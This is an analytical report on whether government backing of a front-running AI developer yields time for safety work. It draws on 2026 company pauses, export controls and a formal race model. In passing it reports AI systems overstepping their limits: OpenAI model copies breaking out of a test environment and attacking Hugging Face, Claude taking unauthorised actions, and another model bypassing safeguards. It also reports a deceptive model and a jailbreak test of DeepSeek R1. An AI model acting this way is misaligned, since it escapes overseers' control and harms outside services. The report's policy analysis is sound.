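# Does state backing of a leading AI developer buy time for safety?

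## The claim and three questions that test it

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds general-purpose AI systems at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. The best known of these few companies are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the United States, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. Frontier developers train their models (the programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude) on very large numbers of specialised chips, and the industry calls the computing power of those chips "compute". The company with the most capable systems at a given time is the leading developer, or front-runner. Its lead is its distance from the next developer, usually counted in months.

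Governments care which AI developer leads. State backing is anything a government does to improve a developer's position, such as providing money, contracts, compute, or guarantees, or restricting its rivals. The sponsor is the government that gives the backing and can withdraw it. Governments usually back a developer for military strength and economic growth, but some argue for it on safety grounds. They say that backing widens the front-runner's lead, and that the front-runner then uses some of that lead to make its systems safe.

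The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, makes the argument for a whole country. Its 2026 report on the automation of AI research recommends tighter export controls and other measures to lengthen the American lead over China. IFP argues that with a longer lead, US companies could move compute out of automated AI research and into alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend. But none of its seven recommendations for extending the lead would require a company to do so.

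There is an economic reason to think companies might do it anyway. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) say in a footnote to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that the larger the gap between the front-runner and the company in second place, the weaker the front-runner's motive to trade safety for speed. The part of a lead that a developer can use for safety without losing first place is its safety margin. They had in mind a race with no finish line, and in such a race the margin shrinks as it is used. A developer that is eight months ahead and holds back for three is then five months ahead, and unless something rebuilds the lead, it has less time to use for safety later.

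The opposing claim is that a state backing an AI developer rarely wants to give it time for safety. In September 2026, while the heads of several American AI companies were asking for some kind of slowdown, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause, saying "the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who reason this way may come to accept a double-digit chance of losing control of an AI system if they think the alternative is lagging behind a rival. Developers may follow them, since a company that expects the state to absorb part of its losses has a reason to take more risk, which economists call moral hazard. A rival government that sees this may well push its own developers harder. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence,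 meaning AI far beyond human ability, is self-defeating for this sort of reason, even when a coalition of democracies runs it like the wartime atomic bomb programme.

Both sides fear a close race. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) warns that neck-and-neck competition with Chinese labs would push firms to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* opposes racing out of much the same fear, that competitors will divert time and money from safety research. The two sides disagree about whether state backing widens the leader's lead or speeds up every developer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concedes part of the objection to backing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that a company in front can pull others toward good practice with more force, "but being ahead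 also accelerates the field".

The two camps can draw opposite conclusions from the same number. IFP says export controls have given the US roughly a tenfold advantage over China in compute, and that this advantage has produced a lead of about eight months. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) starts from a similar tenfold figure but treats it as evidence that leads in AI do not last, because so much more hardware has produced such a small lead. IFP's own estimates lend this some support, since it thinks an advantage of well over a hundredfold would add only several months.

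### What safety work takes

Askell and colleagues write that responsible development requires a company to test a system's safety and security while building it and to study the likely social effects before release. The company also has to be willing to abandon a project or delay a release when the evidence is not good enough.

Testing mostly means trying to make a model misbehave before the public can. Evaluators might ask it for help with a cyberattack, use a known trick (a "jailbreak") to get around its safeguards, and count how often it complies. When the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), did this with a version of DeepSeek's R1, the model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, against 8 per cent for American reference models. These figures are as reported by Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek,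 but they show what a test can measure.

Alignment research is much less settled. It covers both how to train a model and how to look inside a trained one to work out what it is doing. An incident in July 2026 shows why it is needed. By IFP's account, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI infrastructure company Hugging Face. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or to act coherently in the world. Researchers can now study these failures directly, and Amodei believes that an extra year or two of such study would greatly reduce the risk. If that is right, some safety work has to wait until a model is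 capable enough to be worth studying, and by then competitors are close behind.

A company that holds a release back also earns nothing from the model in the meantime, and it may lose the advantages of being first. Askell and colleagues list these as customers who find it expensive to switch, and early access to scarce chips, data and researchers. They also caution that late movers often do better than first movers, since they can copy the front-runner's research and learn from what happened to it. If being first is worth little in AI, companies have less reason to cut corners, and a state has less reason to give any of them a head start.

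A developer is pacing when it deliberately advances capabilities more slowly than it could, so that safety work keeps up. Amodei distinguishes this from a halt. Training continues, but companies take the time they need to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators confirm that they have.

### How a state can back a developer

A contract is the most direct form of backing. In 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A contract with one firm could widen that firm's lead, but these went to four competitors at about the same time, so they probably did little to change the gaps between them.

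Governments also supply compute. The European Union's AI Factories initiative opens public supercomputers to companies, and a Japanese programme of 2024 subsidised projects that expand the computing resources available for AI. Both programmes, cited in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), serve many firms. The paper itself studies a subsidy to a developer's customers. The developer can respond by changing its fees and may capture some of the money that way, so the firm that receives a subsidy is not always the one that ends up better off.

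Land and power take longer to provide and are harder to direct to a particular developer. In July 2025 the US Department of Energy chose four federal sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for private data centres and power plants. The department also makes purchase commitments through its $2.5 billion Transmission Facilitation Program, acting as a guaranteed customer for power lines that private investors might otherwise not finance. IFP counts nearly 1,000 miles of new line that the programme has supported. The department also gives loan guarantees, promising to repay a lender if the borrower fails, so that the borrower pays less interest. In October 2025 it guaranteed $1.6 billion for a subsidiary of American Electric Power to rebuild some 5,000 miles of lines. Better lines may benefit any data centre on the grid, whichever company owns it, but a guarantee on one AI developer's own debts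 would favour that developer alone and carry the clearest risk of moral hazard.

The closest large example of a state taking equity stakes is in chips, where China's Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund buys shares in semiconductor companies. Beijing launched the fund years before the American export controls. Anthropic, which is not a neutral party, thinks Chinese labs and chipmakers still lack what they need despite the money.

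Export controls slow a rival down. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Chhabra (2025), who testified to a Senate committee on Anthropic's behalf, called access to these chips and tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, that a country can stay ahead by accelerating or by holding back its adversary, but that the faster you go, "the less time you have to be careful". Controls suit the safety argument because they widen the gap without taking that time from the leader. But the sponsor can easily relax them. IFP complains that Washington has approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to China and lets Chinese companies rent better ones through cloud services.

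Power lines and export controls help the whole national industry, including the second-placed firm. A state that wants to put one firm ahead of its domestic rivals therefore has to use targeted support, such as an exclusive contract, a reserved block of compute, a shareholding, or a guarantee on that firm's debts. Almost all of these instruments pay for capacity. IFP proposes one exception, in which CAISI would contract with frontier companies to subsidise compute for their alignment teams, but no agency has adopted it.

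### The lead at home and the lead abroad

The eight months in IFP's estimate are the gap between American and Chinese models, not between one American company and the next. Confusing the two gaps makes the safety argument look stronger than it is.

Suppose that company A is one month ahead of company B, that both are American, and that the best Chinese developer is eight months behind A. A finds something worrying in its newest model and wants three months to study it. A could take them and still be five months ahead of the Chinese developer, but B would pass it after one month. If A wants to keep its own lead, its safety margin is one month, and the other seven are of no use unless B slows down too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes roughly this problem. It reported that no single lab could risk slowing down alone, even though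 over 1,200 employees of leading labs had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development.

Amodei said in the ChinaTalk interview that a legislature can bring all the companies in one country under the same law, so each knows that the others are taking the same precautions. He saw no equivalent between Washington and Beijing, beyond modest agreements at the margin, unless someone produced truly convincing evidence of danger. The plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* accordingly treats coordination among companies in democracies and coordination with authoritarian governments as separate steps, and notes that some agreements between companies are legally difficult without government support. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, makes a similar distinction in estimating how much time each route offers. He estimates one to three years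 if the US government secures the lead, and two to nine months if a leading company has only its own lead to use.

A state that leads a rival country can use that lead to gain time for safety by holding all its own developers to the same limits, which does not require backing any one of them. Without such limits, only a firm with a clear lead over its domestic competitors has time to spend on safety. A state that creates such a lead takes on another risk, since IFP itself warns that a growing gap between what one company uses internally and what everyone else has could concentrate a great deal of power in that company.

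### Three questions and nine cases

Three questions can be put to any instance of backing, real or modelled:

1. Did the backing widen the lead?
2. Did the holder of the lead spend any of it on safety?
3. What did the sponsor reward?

A lead is the gap between a front-runner and its pursuers, so a front-runner that speeds up gains nothing if its pursuers speed up by as much. To show that a developer used part of its lead for safety, one needs evidence that it gave something up, such as by delaying a release or moving compute away from capability research. A developer can easily use its lead for other things. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) mentions critics who expect government intervention mainly to protect established firms and their profits. The sponsor's rewards also matter, because if it renews contracts for speed alone, any caution depends on the developer's goodwill, and a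 less careful competitor has a good chance of winning the next round.

No government has backed a single frontier developer for long enough, and with a clear enough result, to answer these questions directly. The evidence therefore has to come from several kinds of case with different strengths and weaknesses. Anthropic's public argument for using part of a lead for safety is the fullest statement of the claim by a company that would have to act on it, though the company stands to gain from the policies it recommends.

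Three sets of formal models come next. In each, an analyst specifies what each competitor can do and stands to gain, then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor would gain by changing its own choice alone. The analyst can run the same race with and without a subsidy or a common rule, a comparison history never allows. In the calibrated model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), three racing labs pass through takeoff, the period of very rapid AI progress, in 18 months, and a common rule would extend it to 69 months. Such figures are only as reliable as the assumptions about what the labs want, but models can also show that a behaviour is at least coherent. In one strategy in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the follower always races, while the leader races to a chosen distance above the safe level and then pauses until either safety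 or its rival catches up, which is close to what the safety argument relies on.

A laboratory experiment observed people's choices instead of relying on some of those assumptions. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The experiment did not test company boards or ministries, but if they behave like these volunteers, a policy that pushes a rival further back may also make that rival more reckless.

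Three episodes outside AI involve real governments and real money: the Manhattan Project after Germany dropped out of the race for the bomb, the German savings banks after they lost their state guarantee, and Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid for Covid-19 vaccines. Their outcomes are known, although in each, much else changed at the same time as the backing. The ninth case is the conduct of the American and Chinese governments toward their own AI developers in 2025 and 2026. It is the only case in which states are backing AI itself, and it is still under way.

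## Anthropic's argument for spending part of a lead on safety

The idea of using part of a lead for safety is older than Anthropic's public case for it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay of June 2024. He expected the US government to take over the development of superintelligence, and he thought a lead over China of a year or two, but not a month or two, would let the project give up some of that lead if alignment proved difficult.

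Dario Amodei made this argument in a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk. DeepSeek had just released R1, a model close to the American ones, and Jordan Schneider asked how Amodei could support export controls after warning for years about racing. Amodei answered that two evenly matched countries would both have good reason to keep racing, because the technology has so much economic and military value. But if the United States were two years ahead, he said, it could spend "six months of those two years" on making its own systems safe and still be ahead.

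Amodei meant the figure of a quarter as an illustration and gave no reason for choosing it. He also called the plan a guess and said it might be futile. He expected a wide lead to help by answering opponents of American safety laws, who had been arguing that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down. Amodei called that argument "absolutely correct". On this reasoning, a wide lead would let the United States regulate without falling behind, but Congress would still have to pass the laws.

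*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, illustrates the idea. OpenBrain, the leading American developer, finds signs that its newest system is deceiving it. In one ending, the company presses on because a Chinese rival is close behind, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, OpenBrain shuts the system down and rebuilds from an older, more transparent one, which uses up its lead. It stays in the race because the president has used emergency powers to give it most of the trailing American companies' compute. The safer ending therefore includes state backing of a single firm, on a scale that no government has tried with AI.

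### The lead Anthropic asked for

Anthropic named its own target in *2028*, published in May 2026. It put the American lead at "at least several months" and thought new policies could stretch it to between 12 and 24 months. It blamed the small gap on Chinese labs getting round export controls by smuggling chips and renting computing power in foreign data centres, which US export law does not cover. It also blamed distillation, in which the labs train a model on the outputs of a better one, collected through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic expects that cutting off this computing power and stopping distillation would let the American advantage in hardware widen the lead. It cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

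The paper describes two versions of 2028. In the good one, Chinese developers cannot match that year's American models until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules for AI. In the bad one, Chinese models are only a few months behind. The paper raises safety when it warns about a close race and when it suggests that a stronger United States could engage Beijing on the subject. But it does not repeat the six months mentioned in the 2025 interview, or say how much of the 12 to 24 months should go to safety. Anthropic's three recommendations are to close the chip loopholes, stop distillation and promote exports of American AI, and a company could benefit from all three without slowing down.

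By September, Amodei wanted the time for safety immediately. *We Must Pace the Frontier* gives two reasons. The first is that, since the summer, AI had become good enough at building the next generation of AI to speed up progress drastically, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is the July attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents with similar motives and more ability could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

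The September essay also ties the slowdown to the lead more tightly than the interview did. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) describes its passage on China, where Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead. If they slow by more, Chinese projects could pull ahead. Yet Amodei wanted an extra year or two for alignment work, and nobody was claiming an American lead of two years.

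The two passages are consistent only if something lengthens the lead or slows China down as well, and Amodei asked for both. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he urged Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. The third step of his plan was coordination with Beijing, which he had been sceptical about in 2025.

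### Leading by example

In Part 2, published on 30 November, Amodei gives a further reason for wanting Anthropic in front, which he calls the Race to the Top. When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, a few recruits choose the company because of it, and Amodei asks them to tell the firms they turned down. He says those firms almost always become much more interested in the practice. He weighs this influence against the speed a leading company adds to the field, and says Anthropic has spent six years trying to manage the tension.

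In a footnote to this passage, Amodei writes that the Race to the Top still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that is not leading. This bears on whether a state should put a careful company first. Mowshowitz (2026) responds to this point in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, and that it draws other companies into both races. He considers even the best current safety practices woefully inadequate, so he thinks this is a bad trade, especially if a company could set the same example from second place. Whether the trade is bad depends on how good the copied practices are and how much speed the leader adds. Neither he nor Amodei estimates the added speed.

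In Part 2, Amodei also calls for laws that would leave less of the decision to companies. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, who are independent inspectors with roughly an employee's access. He also wants the government to be able to block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Such a law would let even a company with a close domestic rival use the lead over China for safety, which no proposal in *2028* would do.

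### How long the lead was in late 2026

The leads researchers measured in late 2026 were much shorter than the ones in these plans. Sebastian Raschka, who writes on machine learning, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, one anyone can download and run, was about three months behind the best closed models on the market. That model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. In November it found that the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic were roughly level.

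Amodei's estimate is a little more generous. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage of Part 2 in which he writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a quarter of the lead goes to safety, as in his 2025 example, the time available for safety would be as follows.

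| Lead | Length | A quarter of it |
|---|---|---|
| Over China, Amodei's example in ChinaTalk (2025) | 24 months | 6 months |
| Over China, Anthropic's goal for 2028 | 12 to 24 months | 3 to 6 months |
| Over China, Amodei's upper range, quoted by StanislavKrym | 6 to 12 months | 6 weeks to 3 months |
| Over open-weight models in cybersecurity, Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months | about 7 weeks |
| Over the best open-weight model, Raschka | about 3 months | about 3 weeks |
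| Between Anthropic and OpenAI, Epoch AI | roughly none | roughly none |

The two open-weight figures only approximate the lead over China. American labs have stronger models that they have not released, which would make the true lead longer, but Chinese labs have also started to keep their best models to themselves, as Anthropic observes in *2028*, which would shorten it. Even so, a three-month gap two years before 2028 already looks like the worse of the two scenarios for that year.

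A month of lead also represents more progress than it used to. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At that rate, a developer that pauses for six weeks gives up as much progress as it would have in twelve weeks in 2025. Safety researchers still gain only six weeks to work, unless AI has sped up their work by as much.

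### The delays of 2026 and what caused them

Both leading American companies slowed down in 2026, and the first delays followed accidents. Anthropic paused some of its training after Claude took unauthorised actions. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company said it needed time to install real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes, the closed environments in which it tests models. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Product teams stopped building new features, and researchers who normally work on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, switched to safeguards. This is good evidence that Anthropic gave something up, since those engineers would otherwise have been building products.

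OpenAI also acted after an accident. It delayed training its most powerful models in September, when an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Some people in the industry credited the pauses to an open letter that both companies had endorsed within hours of its publication. One of them, a commentator widely thought to be an OpenAI researcher, called the pauses a possible success for pacing but hoped that next time the companies would act "before there's any absurd loss of control events" (Fortune, 2026).

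Later that month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests. The *Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

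A lead cannot explain OpenAI's decision to withhold its model. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described Anthropic that same month as winning the race and beating OpenAI at its own game, so OpenAI was level at best. If companies slowed down only when they were comfortably ahead, OpenAI would have released the model. More likely, the model failed a test and the company thought selling it would cost more than waiting. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a worse product, so holding it back is less of a sacrifice than it first appears.

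Anthropic's delay in November is the closest thing to a front-runner spending its lead. Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to at least January because it wanted better alignment and better protection for its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He said no incident had prompted the decision. ABC News reported that Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. A six-week delay is about a quarter of a six-month lead, the same share as in Amodei's 2025 example, and nearly half of Raschka's three months. However, Anthropic had no measurable lead over OpenAI.

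So the lead over China may have made the delay tolerable, but something else must explain why Anthropic was willing to wait when it had an equally strong domestic rival. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems that autumn, in which case Anthropic gave up little ground. The same commenter suspected that American labs had become less worried about China since they made distillation harder. Another asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would have switched its computers to the later stages of training anyway. Public information doesn't settle that question, but embedded evaluators with access to the company's records should be able to.

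Responding for the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, Lifland (2026) uses its forecasting model in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* to estimate that the six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining waits. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher. If he is roughly right, the delay used up very little of Anthropic's lead, and its value has to come from what the company does in those weeks. Better protection for model weights would also help a front-runner commercially, since a rival that steals the weights closes the gap.

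Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. This directly targets recursive self-improvement. Lifland's group estimates that such a rule, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the coming takeoff, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require at first, the estimated delays are about two months for the former and three and a half to five months for the latter. These are medians of very wide ranges, but they suggest that a short restriction on how a company uses its models can slow progress more than a longer gap between training runs.

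Investors did not visibly object. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay. Many things can move a newly listed share, but the rise does not fit the view that markets punish any company that slows down. In Part 2, Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that it sometimes does the right thing at a cost, but adds that at other times it does not, or circumstances leave it no choice.

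### Clauses that tie delay to being ahead

A company can also tie delay to its lead in its written rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company must have before it builds more capable models, used to include a promise to stop training if a model crossed a set threshold, unless the company could be certain that the model would be safe. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that the new policy allows more flexible responses, and that one executive told *TIME* it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" when "competitors are blazing ahead".

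*TIME* also reported the condition that replaced it. Anthropic would delay development if its leaders believed both that the company was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This condition turns the safety argument for a lead into a company rule, and it shows the argument's weakness. A company that is level with its rival, or slightly behind, has no duty under the rule to delay, however dangerous its model. Anthropic's own leaders also decide whether it is ahead. If two American firms with such rules were nearly level, each could sincerely judge that it was not in the lead, and neither would have to delay.

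OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, by contrast, lets the company adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. Under both policies, a company's caution depends partly on what its competitors do. A state could strengthen either company's promise by giving that company a clear lead or by applying the same rules to all developers.

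Later events in 2026 did not closely follow the February clause. OpenAI shelved a model without being ahead, and Anthropic delayed pretraining when it had almost no domestic lead. Companies may therefore be more willing to slow down than their formal promises require, at least for a few weeks. But a company can end a voluntary delay whenever it chooses. Anthropic wrote in a 2026 report proposing a coordinated pause that one laboratory pausing alone would accomplish much less, according to an account from Fudan University.

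### Who sets the pace

Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, believes that Amodei means what he writes, but objects that the person proposing the slowdown runs the company that is winning. He thinks the proposals in the September essay would all benefit Anthropic, which could revise them once they got in its way. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's stock market listing. The essay gives some support to the claim that the proposals favor Anthropic. Amodei recommends coordinated pacing partly because it would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and a slowdown that leaves everyone's position unchanged benefits the leader.

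Karpf has a more practical objection to the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. He argues that an evaluator who works beside Anthropic's staff for a fraction of their pay will sooner or later apply for a job there. He expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to police Enron. Amodei's November proposals answer part of this objection, since they would make evaluators compulsory and let the government block a model. They leave open who would pay the evaluators and how much.

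This affects whether a state's backing can secure safety at all. If the front-runner chooses when to slow down, for how long, and who checks, the state has helped create a lead but has only a promise that it will be used for safety. Export controls show this problem most clearly, because Washington can't withdraw their benefits from one careless American company without also withdrawing them from the rest.

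### Whether slowing down helps China

Some critics think any slowdown is a mistake. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, believes that Amodei's plan threatens both ways a country can win in AI, which are to produce the open-weight model everyone else builds on or to reach superintelligence first. He says China is already ahead on the first, since people downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months. He argues that American companies could not release competing open models under a regime that expects owners to be able to recall them.

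His point about open models is about recall and inspection, and a government could slow the training of the most powerful systems without applying those rules to weaker ones. The point about superintelligence is harder to answer, because Amodei called the same point correct in 2025. Amodei's reply in Part 2, as Mowshowitz summarises it, is that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei backs three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to protect that advantage. Anthropic's account of distillation would give him another reply, although he does not seem to use it. If Chinese labs stay close largely by copying American models, they'll have less to copy when the Americans slow down, and a pause would shrink the lead by less than its length suggests. How much less depends on how much of the Chinese labs' progress comes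 from their own work, and *2028* itself credits them with world-class talent.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts the premise that a large lead makes anyone safer. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* he lists seven assumptions in *2028* that he considers unfounded, the last being that close competition discourages responsible AI. He cites a formal race model in which extra competitors make things worse in some conditions and better in others. He adds that Anthropic leaves out a drawback of tighter chip controls, which is that they make cooperation with Beijing harder. The two countries may need to cooperate on chips in particular if they ever want to verify an agreement through checks built into the hardware. Ding allows that the controls may still be worth having. China's commerce ministry gave him some support in September,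 when it dismissed Amodei's essay requesting a chip ban and a slowdown as Cold War thinking.

Ding's other main objection concerns timing. In January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and the paper of May 2026 moved the date to 2028. If the decisive period is ten years away, Ding argues, controls that push China to build its own chips could do more harm than good. Amodei had conceded to ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, but he thought the period that mattered would end by 2030 at the latest. So they mostly disagree about dates. Evidence since May favours Amodei on how fast the models improve, and METR found that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. That evidence has less bearing on Ding's historical claim that armies and economies take decades to absorb a general-purpose technology. A lead in models gives a country military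 dominance only if absorption is quick.

An American lead might also frighten Beijing into acting. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics that warned that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. On this view, the 24-month lead that *2028* hopes for could be more dangerous than a six-month one, and a sponsor could not gain time for safety simply by extending the lead.

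Lifland has the opposite worry, that no lead available to the United States is long enough. He and his colleagues think that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because they do not expect anyone to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence within a year or two. They would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. They would have it resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing, while working to slow China down. That fallback is close to Amodei's September position, but he would start by using the existing lead, while they would first try to negotiate a slowdown that made a lead unnecessary.

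## The racing-to-the-precipice model with a subsidy added

Amodei's plan depends on a front-runner being willing to give up part of its lead for safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that gives a reason why a self-interested front-runner would do so, and a formula for how much of its lead it would give up. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute released the paper as a report in 2013, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016.

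### How the race works

Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, a random number between 0 and some maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing, including the winner.

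A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the team's enmity toward the rival. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

The maximum ability, µ, determines how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much as the difference between the best possible team and the worst. If µ is much larger, weak teams can't make up the difference by being reckless, and the race is safer. Armstrong and colleagues think people can do little about µ except steer research toward approaches in which teams gain little from recklessness.

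Now suppose every team can see the others' capabilities, the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap, D, of 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the second team can overtake it by dropping just below 0.4. That is dangerous, but it gives the second team a payoff of almost 0.4, while staying behind would give it half of 0.6, or 0.3, so it overtakes. If the leader chooses 0.4 instead, the second team would have to drop below 0.2 to win, and staying behind would also be worth 0.2. It gains nothing by overtaking, so the leader wins.

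In general, the second team stays out when s − D ≤ (1 − e)s, or equivalently when s ≤ D/e. The leader wants its AI to work, so it chooses the highest safety at which it still wins, which is D/e, or 1 if D/e is larger than 1. A wider lead makes the leader safer, and a more hostile rival makes it less safe.

In the example, the leader spends 0.4 on safety with a lead of only 0.2. It can do that because the second team also wants to avoid a disaster and takes some precautions of its own. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give the second team's safety as (1 − e)D/e, which is 0.2 here. As enmity (e) rises toward 1, the second team's safety falls to zero and the leader's falls to the size of its lead (D).

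The enmity in the formula is the rival's. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity and mention unequal levels only as a possible refinement, but the leader's own enmity plays no part in the derivation, because a leader would always rather win at a given level of safety than lose to someone less careful. How careful the leader can be and still win depends on how much the second team would mind losing, which a state can influence without meaning to.

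### Paying the leader

Armstrong and colleagues' model has no sponsor. The extension below is this report's own, as are its figures and any later variations not credited to another author. Suppose a state gives the leader something that raises its capability by g. The gap becomes D + g, and by the same reasoning the leader's safety becomes (D + g)/e, up to a maximum of 1.

For two teams with µ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster without a subsidy is 67 per cent, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have. A subsidy of 0.2 lowers it to 47 per cent, a subsidy of 0.5 to 21 per cent, and a subsidy of 1 to zero. (For any subsidy g from 0 to 1, the average risk is 2/3 − g + g³/3.) These are large subsidies. The average gap between two such teams is one third, so even 0.2 makes the average lead 60 per cent larger, and a subsidy of 1 equals the difference between the best possible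 team and the worst. Nobody knows how to convert dollars or chips into units of g. A model of cheaper compute would need to specify how much capability the money buys, whereas this one assumes it.

With five teams instead of two, a subsidy of 0.2 for the leader lowers the risk from 83 per cent to 63 per cent. Merging the five teams into two would lower it to 67 per cent without any subsidy, if the merged teams were no more capable than the original ones. Armstrong and colleagues recommend mergers for this reason.

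The state also has to back the leading team. If it gives 0.2 to the second team by mistake, the average risk with two teams rises from 67 to 79 per cent, because the money usually closes the gap instead of widening it. If it chose between the two by tossing a coin, the average risk would be 63 per cent, hardly better than with no subsidy. The mistake does the most harm when the subsidy is just big enough to bring the second team level. It does no harm when the two are already level, as Anthropic and OpenAI roughly were in late 2026, because a subsidy to either team then creates a lead.

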